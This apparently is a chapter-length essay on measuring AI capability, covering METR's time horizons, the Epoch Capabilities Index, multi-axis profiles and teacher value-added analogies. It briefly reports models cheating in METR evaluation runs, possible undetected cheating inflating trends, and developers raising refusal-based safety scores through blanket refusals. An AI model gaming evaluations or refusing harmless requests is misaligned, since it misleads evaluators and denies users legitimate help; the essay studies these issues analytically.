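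The best argument for rating AI models with a single number is that their results on many tests are correlated. A model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard predicts fairly well how it did on most of the individual tests. This makes the average useful for choosing between a small model and a much larger one, whether the correlation comes from intelligence or simply from the amount of training.

The prediction seems weaker among the best models, where people most want to use it. Sha and Zhao calculate an effective number of dimensions by squaring each dimension's share of the variation and dividing 1 by the sum of the squares. The result is 1 if one dimension accounts for all the variation and 2 if two account for half each. It was 1.7 for the whole leaderboard. Within groups of 500 models with similar totals, it was 1.4 in the upper middle of the ranking and 2.5 at the top. Sha and Zhao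 suggest that developers of the strongest models had concentrated on different skills, such as reasoning or following instructions. The leaderboard did not cover the leading commercial models, which may follow a different pattern.

Narrow measures can also do harm when people are rewarded for scoring well on them. As with the teacher's bonus for basic skills, a precise score for compassion could be valid and still be a harmful target if people became less honest to raise it.

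### Why a vague construct makes gaming harder to detect

Researchers can detect score inflation by comparing gains on two tests, as they did in Texas, but only if people agree on what the second test should show. People could dispute the Texas results partly because nobody had settled exactly which reading skills the gains were supposed to represent.

The correlation between the two tests affects how much a researcher can learn from comparing them. Suppose that real improvements follow the same pattern as differences between honest test-takers. If the tests have a correlation of 0.9, a real gain of 1 standard deviation on the first should come with a gain of about 0.9 on the second. A gain of only 0.1 would then be strong evidence of inflation. But if the correlation is 0.1, as it might be for two tests of something as loosely defined as bias, a gain of 0.1 is what one would expect from a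 real improvement, so it gives no reason to suspect gaming.

A vague label can also mislead people when nobody is trying to game the measure. A developer who makes a model better at reasoning will probably raise its accuracy on BBQ, and may then report that the model is less biased. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in announcements of new commercial models, so readers often can't check the claim against another result.

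Safety scores provide a clearer opportunity for gaming. Some benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and others penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models which did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. A developer can therefore raise a "safety" score based on refusals by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. This is plainly an exploit if the definition of safety counts needless refusals against a model, but if the definition omits them, the developer can say that the model has become more cautious, as intended.

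Sun and Schwitzgebel apply Goodhart's law to the moralometer, and expect people to find and exploit its errors unless it depends on something nobody can fake. They also worry about every employer using the same one. At present, an applicant whom one employer misjudges may get a fairer hearing from the next. With a shared score, every employer would make the same mistake, and everyone would have a reason to learn the same tricks.

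They still recommend that researchers make moral measures easy to understand, so that other people can see which values went into them and object. They accept that publishing the criteria could help people look good on the test, and they answer that nobody should use these scores to draw conclusions about individuals.

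## Measuring the trend instead of the level

METR, the organisation that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, rates AI models by the length of software task they can complete, measured in a programmer's working time. An hour of a programmer's work is meaningful to people who have never seen the test, whereas a percentage on a benchmark has no fixed unit. People mostly cite METR's results for how fast the task length is growing. A growth rate looks attractive to anyone worried about Goodhart's law, because if practice and leaks make every model look twice as capable as it is, comparing this year's model with last year's still gives the right growth rate. American school districts have judged teachers by their pupils' progress for a related reason, since progress does not depend on the pupils' starting ability.

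### From timed programmers to a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals with about five years of relevant experience to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

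An AI model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, usually six to eight times each. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task. For each model, a computer finds the h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so going from 30 minutes to 2 hours counts as the same step as going from 2 hours to 8. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly the success probability falls as tasks get longer.

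Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model should pass 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at 2-hour tasks and 20% at 8-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the success rate would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 2-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so two hours is what a new employee or a freelancer would need. Somebody who already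 knew the project might need much less.

### The trend since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and covered 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. GPT-2, released in 2019, could manage tasks that take a programmer about two seconds.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times for both versions.

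| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row matches partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the same period shows 4.6-fold growth a year on the old tasks and 6.9-fold growth on the new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both collections. Because the collections overlap so heavily, their agreement on exponential growth is not independent confirmation.

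The larger collection soon had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she already thought that forecast looked much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

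A time horizon saturates differently from an ordinary benchmark, because once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the test can't show where its ability ends. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit.

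Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Programmers with jobs might also struggle to find the time.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

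The update also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar division, with faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, and both are easy to reward in training because a program can check the answers. The 3.6-month figure is therefore good evidence about work a program can mark, but much weaker evidence about choosing what to work on.

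### How far the estimates depend on the analysis

In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry examined how much the horizons depend on modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry found that other reasonable curves would lower those horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons.

In one experiment, he changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

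The human timings are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, for the same reason that scholarship winners tend to be less able than their marks suggest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. He still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

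Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. They let the relationship bend wherever the results of 26 models required it, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. (Gregory Lewis makes the general complaint in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*: nobody has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement.)

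To check their version, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted the results on the others. It did better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the benefit came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, their version and the baseline nearly coincided.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so the chart seems to be a good record of how well models do on these tasks, even where its minutes measure difficulty poorly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time on tasks longer than about 30 hours. Any extension to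 longer tasks therefore needs the same check.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling comes almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. This is partly right. If a collection has 20 tasks that take 1 to 2 hours, 20 that take 2 to 4 hours, and so on, each additional 20 tasks that models learn to solve will roughly double the horizon, so steady progress through the list looks exponential. But models still have to solve another 20 tasks every few months, and the formula doesn't guarantee that, because release dates play no part in fitting the curves. The post's other point, that developers are actively trying to improve at this kind of task, is harder to answer.

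### When inflation cancels out

The effect of score inflation on the trend depends on whether the inflation is itself growing. Let the real horizon be the one a model would have on fresh tasks of the same kind, without cheating or special practice. Then

measured horizon = inflation factor × real horizon.

The doubling time over a period is the number of months divided by the number of doublings. Tenfold growth is 3.32 doublings, so a horizon that grows tenfold in a year doubles about every 3.6 months (12/3.32). Fivefold growth is one doubling fewer, or 2.32, so the doubling time is about 5.2 months (12/2.32).

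| | Start | A year later | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 hours | 40 hours | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Real horizon if inflation is always 2 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Real horizon if inflation grows from 1 to 2 | 4 hours | 20 hours | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The difference matters a good deal for forecasts. Suppose we want to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Extending the measured trend from 40 hours gives about 20 months. If inflation has always been 2, the true answer is 24 months, because the real horizon is one doubling behind. If inflation grew from 1 to 2 over the past year and keeps doubling every year, the answer is 34 months.

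Any constant error cancels in the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human timings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's timings raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

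One possible error would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, the error grows as models move on to them, and real progress has been faster than the chart shows.

Several other errors could make inflation grow, including undetected cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended greatly on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, so if newer models cheat more and evaluators miss some of it, the measured trend will be too steep.

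Leaks could have the same effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and Barry found that leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that gap came from a handful of tasks about making programs run better, which makes it less suspicious because Opus 4.6 is generally good at that kind of work. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

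Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the trend and real work is widening. He compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For September 2026, he puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matches the models more closely, the ratios drop to 33 and 41.

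Even a ratio of 33 would leave the trend intact if it stayed constant, since an hour of messy real work may be harder than an hour of tidy test work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, as one would expect if inflation were growing. This is a reason for caution more than a measurement of inflation, because four months is a short period and he derived the longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of from METR's own tests.

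### Judging teachers by their pupils' progress

The corresponding measure for teachers is the value-added score. A district predicts each pupil's result from earlier results and sometimes from other facts, such as family income. A teacher's value-added score is the average difference between her pupils' actual and predicted results.

Suppose Ms Allen's class averages 74 points, and pupils with the same starting scores usually reach 75. Mr Brown's class averages 52, and pupils with the same starting scores as his usually reach 46. Her value-added is −1 and his is +6, although her class scored much higher. If practising the test format had raised every pupil's score in the district by 10 points in both years, neither value-added figure would change.

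In 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein published a test of whether such scores measure teaching. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade, but when he applied the usual formulas to data from North Carolina, they gave fifth-grade teachers large "effects" on fourth-grade gains. Schools evidently do not assign pupils to teachers at random. If a principal gives one teacher several pupils who have just done unusually badly, some of them only had a bad day, and the teacher will get credit when their scores recover.

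Other economists, including Dan Goldhaber and Duncan Chaplin, later showed that a formula can fail Rothstein's test and still rate teachers fairly, for example if it already accounts for the information the school used to assign pupils. Failing the test gives reason to suspect bias but doesn't show how much there is.

In 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff used school and tax records for more than a million children to study what happened when teachers moved between schools or grades. If a teacher's high value-added came only from being given promising pupils, a grade she joined should not improve as much as her record predicted. But the average score of the whole grade changed by almost exactly the predicted amount.

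They also followed the pupils into adulthood. Those whose teachers had high value-added were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. One year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. These findings make it hard to dismiss value-added as test preparation, because being good at multiple-choice tests in school doesn't by itself raise an adult's pay.

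Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and at first got similar results. But he found that grades that gained better teachers also tended to have better-prepared pupils that year, and after adjusting for this he estimated a moderate bias. Chetty and his colleagues disputed the adjustment, but both sides agree that the scores contain real information about teachers.

That information came from a period when teachers had little to gain from a high value-added score. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff warned that teaching to the test or cheating could make the scores less informative once districts used them to judge teachers. They had already seen a hint of this in a 2011 version of the work, which left out the teachers with the highest value-added. Their pupils' scores too often jumped and then fell back the next year, which was one of the two signs that Jacob and Levitt had used to find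 altered answer sheets in Chicago.

### What happened when the stakes rose

From 2009, a federal grant competition called Race to the Top encouraged states to include pupils' progress in teachers' evaluations, and most states did. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that reformed teacher evaluation at different times and found that, on average, the reforms had no detectable effect on pupils' achievement.

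An experiment in Nashville had a similar result. Matthew Springer and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group of middle-school mathematics teachers up to $15,000 a year if their pupils made large gains. Over three years, their pupils did no better overall than the pupils of teachers without the offer. The bonuses apparently did not improve teaching, but they did not inflate the scores either, so a reward does not always produce gaming. The teachers may not have known how to raise the gains by either method.

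Stronger pressure did change behaviour in Washington, D.C., which began dismissing teachers with poor ratings. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that teachers who narrowly received a low rating were more likely to leave than those who narrowly avoided one, and that the low-rated teachers who stayed improved their ratings. This is only indirect evidence about value-added, because the ratings relied heavily on classroom observation and most teachers had no value-added score.

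Houston offers a closer comparison, since its pupils took both the state test and a second test that mattered less. Sean Corcoran, Jennifer Jennings and Andrew Beveridge found that teachers had larger effects on the state test than on the second test, but those effects faded faster. They also found that many teachers who looked excellent on one test looked ordinary on the other. Luck and differences in what the tests cover explain some of that, but one would also expect drill to produce gains that fade unusually quickly.

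Growth targets can also give schools a reason to hold back that they would not have if they were judged only by their final scores. North Carolina paid bonuses to school staff when pupils' gains exceeded a target based on their earlier scores, so a very good year made the next year's target harder. Hugh Macartney found evidence that schools held back in response, especially where they would teach the same pupils for several more years.

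### When a trend is harder to exploit

Anyone judged by growth can look better by lowering the starting point. A teacher who gives the September test herself may accept tired pupils, because low scores make their later progress look larger. Lower estimates for GPT-4 likewise produced part of the faster doubling time in METR's revision, though METR had no such motive. It therefore helps if someone other than whoever is being judged measures the starting point and tests old and new models on the same tasks in the same way.

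The starting point can also shift without anyone deliberately changing it. Measuring growth in a character score removes reference bias only if pupils continue to judge themselves by the same standards, and a school that improves their conduct may well raise those standards too.

A trend over a short period is affected more by luck than a single score is. Suppose pupils' abilities have a variance of 1 and each test adds luck with a variance of 1, as in the earlier example of selection, so half the variation in scores is real. If real progress over a year has a variance of 0.2, the luck from both tests adds 2, so measured gains have a variance of 2.2. Only 0.2/2.2, or 9%, of the variation in gains is real. Averaging over a class removes much of the luck, but a district that rewards the best single year will still reward a good deal of it.

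Longer trends reduce this problem, and they also reduce the effect of an inflated measurement. If the last measurement is inflated to double its real value, fivefold growth over one year appears as tenfold growth. Over six years, the same inflation would make a real doubling time of 7.8 months appear as 7 months. The long-run trend in METR's chart is therefore much harder to distort than the recent acceleration, which forecasters argue about most.

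How hard it is to fake a trend depends mostly on whether the inflation has to accumulate. A fifth-grade teacher who drills her pupils every spring can produce the same false gain each year, because each new class arrives without her drill. Her pupils then start sixth grade with inflated scores and seem to learn little there, which makes their next teacher look worse. METR's chart instead compares each new model with all the earlier ones. A developer whose training doubles its model's measured horizon gets one false doubling, and has to inflate the next model's horizon fourfold to get another. At one false doubling a year, the horizon would be inflated 32-fold after five years, and a modest number of fresh tasks would expose it.

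Inflation can still build up for years if it is slow. Between 2009 and 2024, American state test scores rose faster than scores on NAEP, the national test, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, or nearly 0.4 in total. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year, and no one could have detected it from the state scores alone.

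## Two-dimensional scores and ability profiles

Several groups that evaluate AI models now publish two or more scores for each model to show differences that a total hides. Developers may also find it harder to inflate several scores at once. But extra scores make it harder to choose between models, so it helps to know first how useful a good single score can be.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

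The research group Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%, and α controls how quickly the score rises in between. This resembles Arena's calculation, with a benchmark in place of one of the opponents. A computer looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

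The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 0.1 for two tests and the older one has a difficulty of 130. An early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 130. A later model scores 73% on the old test, so its capability is 140. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test has a difficulty of 150. The newest model takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 160. The index can continue in this way after the old test is saturated, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

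Inflated scores can also distort other models' estimates through these links. If the middle model had seen some of the new test's answers and scored 50% on it, the new test's difficulty would appear to be only 140. The newest model's estimated capability would then drop to 150, even though its own score had not changed. A leak that helped one model matters less when many models link the two tests, but the errors from a leak that helped most of them would not average out.

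Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index inherits other flaws from its benchmarks, including faulty questions, unequal test conditions and a bias towards mathematics and reasoning. The choice of benchmarks affects the weights, even though nobody sets them by hand. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

The size of a step on the scale also depends on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This matters for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration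 38% of the time on average.

Despite these problems, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation within benchmarks that had more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also found that model rankings on two benchmarks typically have a correlation of 0.73, and still 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

### Claudiness

Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the one that explains the most of the remaining variation.

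The first component accounted for about half the variation and looked like general capability. The second weighted long computer tasks positively, and video understanding and very hard mathematics negatively. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". This second component accounted for only slightly more variation than it would in random data, and Burnham had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models.

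The large first component in these data, which cover models from 2025 and earlier, may reflect a single underlying ability. Burnham also suggests that it may arise because developers work on many separate abilities at once, since customers want them all. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If developers do have to work for each improvement separately, the index could rise quickly while models improved little at tasks nobody had trained them for.

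A single number may also summarise the differences between models less well than it used to. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%. Krakauer treats the decline as provisional because the most recent group contained only four models, and the best of them scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks.

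### Performance and generality

Evaluators can choose a second dimension they care about instead of looking for one in the data. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the mental work that people do.

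*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. The chatbots of 2024 were general but only "Emerging", the level below Competent. A single combined score would have ranked AlphaGo either above or below the chatbots, and both rankings would have been misleading.

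The two dimensions are not fully separate, because generality depends on the level of performance required. Suppose model A outperforms the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks and the 90th percentile on 30, while for model B the figures are 60 and 50. Model A is then more general at the Competent level, and model B at the Expert level. Choosing the 100 tasks also brings back the problem of choosing weights.

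According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality, objecting that Morris and colleagues had treated it as a choice between "narrow" and "general". Google DeepMind has since moved towards a full profile of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of human cognitive abilities and argues that earlier efforts covered too few of them and lacked good comparisons with people.

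### Score and cost

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, plots each model's score against its cost per task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles at one setting and 87.5% at another that used 172 times as much computation. A ranking by score alone would show the 12-point gain but not the extra computation.

Suppose model A costs $1 per task and solves 60% of tasks, while model B costs $10 and solves 90%. If each failure costs F dollars to fix, the expected cost per task is 1 + 0.4F with A and 10 + 0.1F with B, so B is cheaper when F is above $30. A student who can try again should probably use A, while a company whose staff spend an hour repairing each failure should use B. Both can decide from the chart, whereas anyone computing a single "value for money" score would have to assume a value for F.

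### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares success on one try with success on every try. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The strict score for a family is the probability that a model answers each of its four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

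The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. The strict scores also separated them better, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A drop was inevitable, because succeeding 16 times in a row is much harder than succeeding once. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The actual rate is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the families. This helps users, who can learn which questions to check. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception.

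The strict score falls sharply when a model fails occasionally. Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model six times and calculated the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, that chance is 1/3. If the model answers the other three questions in the family correctly every time, its one-try score for the family is 96%, but its strict score is 33%.

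These results don't show that models are less dependable than people. The people who tried the first question in each family got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' one-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the best models' dependability on ordinary easy questions is probably higher than 85.8%.

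### A version of the index with four axes

A single score can be inadequate for comparing people with models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of test-takers can account for both results.

Researchers therefore fitted a version of the Epoch index with four abilities instead of one. They named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). In late August 2026, the leading models were ahead of every group of people, including committees of experts, on the science axis, though this partly reflects how much the models can recall. They had roughly reached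 the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis. They had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence but were still behind the experts.

The four axes are much less certain than the single index, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that each new release in a family of models was probably better than the last. Even with these constraints, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The assumption about new releases is sensible for filling gaps, but it makes the results weaker evidence that those releases had improved.

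### Matching demands to abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose their scales in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates a question's demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, if someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, the question of where she will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

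GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and 15 models answered them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions whose other demands are no higher. Zhou and colleagues describe a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

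For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on each model's record of successes and failures. They evaluated it with the standard measure, AUROC, which is how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The table compares ADeLe with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

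| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's advantage appears on unfamiliar questions, where predictions are most useful. But its score for predicting o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* claims about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. That number matches ADeLe's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but the score is not the percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o was 0.83.

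Prediction may not require all eighteen numbers, since Zhou and colleagues got similar results from only six of the scales. The full set is more useful for finding out why a model fails or what a benchmark really tests. For example, a set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

Adding other models to the comparison can change a model's place on the Epoch index, but not its ADeLe profile. Leaked answers can still inflate a profile, just as they inflate a total score, because the questions come from public benchmarks. Rating how unusual a question is helps to allow for memorisation, but it can't show whether a particular model has seen the answer. ADeLe also covered only text, and had few questions hard enough to find the limits of the best models.

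### Profiles of people and second opinions

Personality inventories usually report a profile, and a total of the Big Five traits would be of little use. Suppose Dana scores 62 for conscientiousness and 41 for extraversion, while Erik scores 41 and 62. They have the same total, but a publisher hiring a proofreader would probably prefer Dana, and a travel company hiring a tour guide might prefer Erik. A higher score is not always better, either, since a very agreeable person may find it hard to refuse a bad request.

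Having someone else rate the same trait can also help. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how people rated themselves, and how their friends rated them, with how they did on laboratory tests and exercises. People were better judges of their own anxiety, friends were better judges of qualities related to intelligence, and the two were about equally accurate on traits such as talkativeness. The following year, In-Sue Oh, Gang Wang and Michael Mount pooled studies of working adults and found that ratings by other people predicted job performance better than self-ratings did.

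Using both ratings reduces error if the raters make different mistakes. If half the variation in each rating reflects real differences between applicants and the errors are independent, two thirds of the variation in the average rating reflects real differences. The gain is smaller if the applicant chooses the other rater.

A gap between a person's self-rating and a colleague's rating is harder to interpret. If Dana rates her own conscientiousness at 62 and a colleague rates it at 50, she may be exaggerating, or the colleague may see only the work she finds dull. The research on ratings by others is also weak evidence about how colleagues rate a friend when they know their answers will decide whether the friend gets the job.

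Consistency is less informative on a questionnaire than on questions with right answers. According to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who are asked the same personality question twice give the same answer about 73% of the time. Among language models, Qwen did so 54% of the time and Gemma 99%. Another model, Scout, repeated its answers more consistently than people did but also agreed more often with statements that contradicted each other. Judged only by its repeated answers, Scout would seem to have a stable personality.

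### Whether more dimensions are harder to game

A developer can plausibly inflate one score easily but twenty only with difficulty. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to make it rank first. The paper assumes that this training raises the score on each chosen task to 100% and leaves the other scores unchanged.

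On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the median model needed training on 16 subjects if the ranking used average scores, and on 44 or 45 if it used win rates. A model's win rate on a subject is the share of models it equals or beats. On BBH, the set of reasoning tasks, the median model needed training on 13 of 24 tasks with average scores and 22 with win rates.

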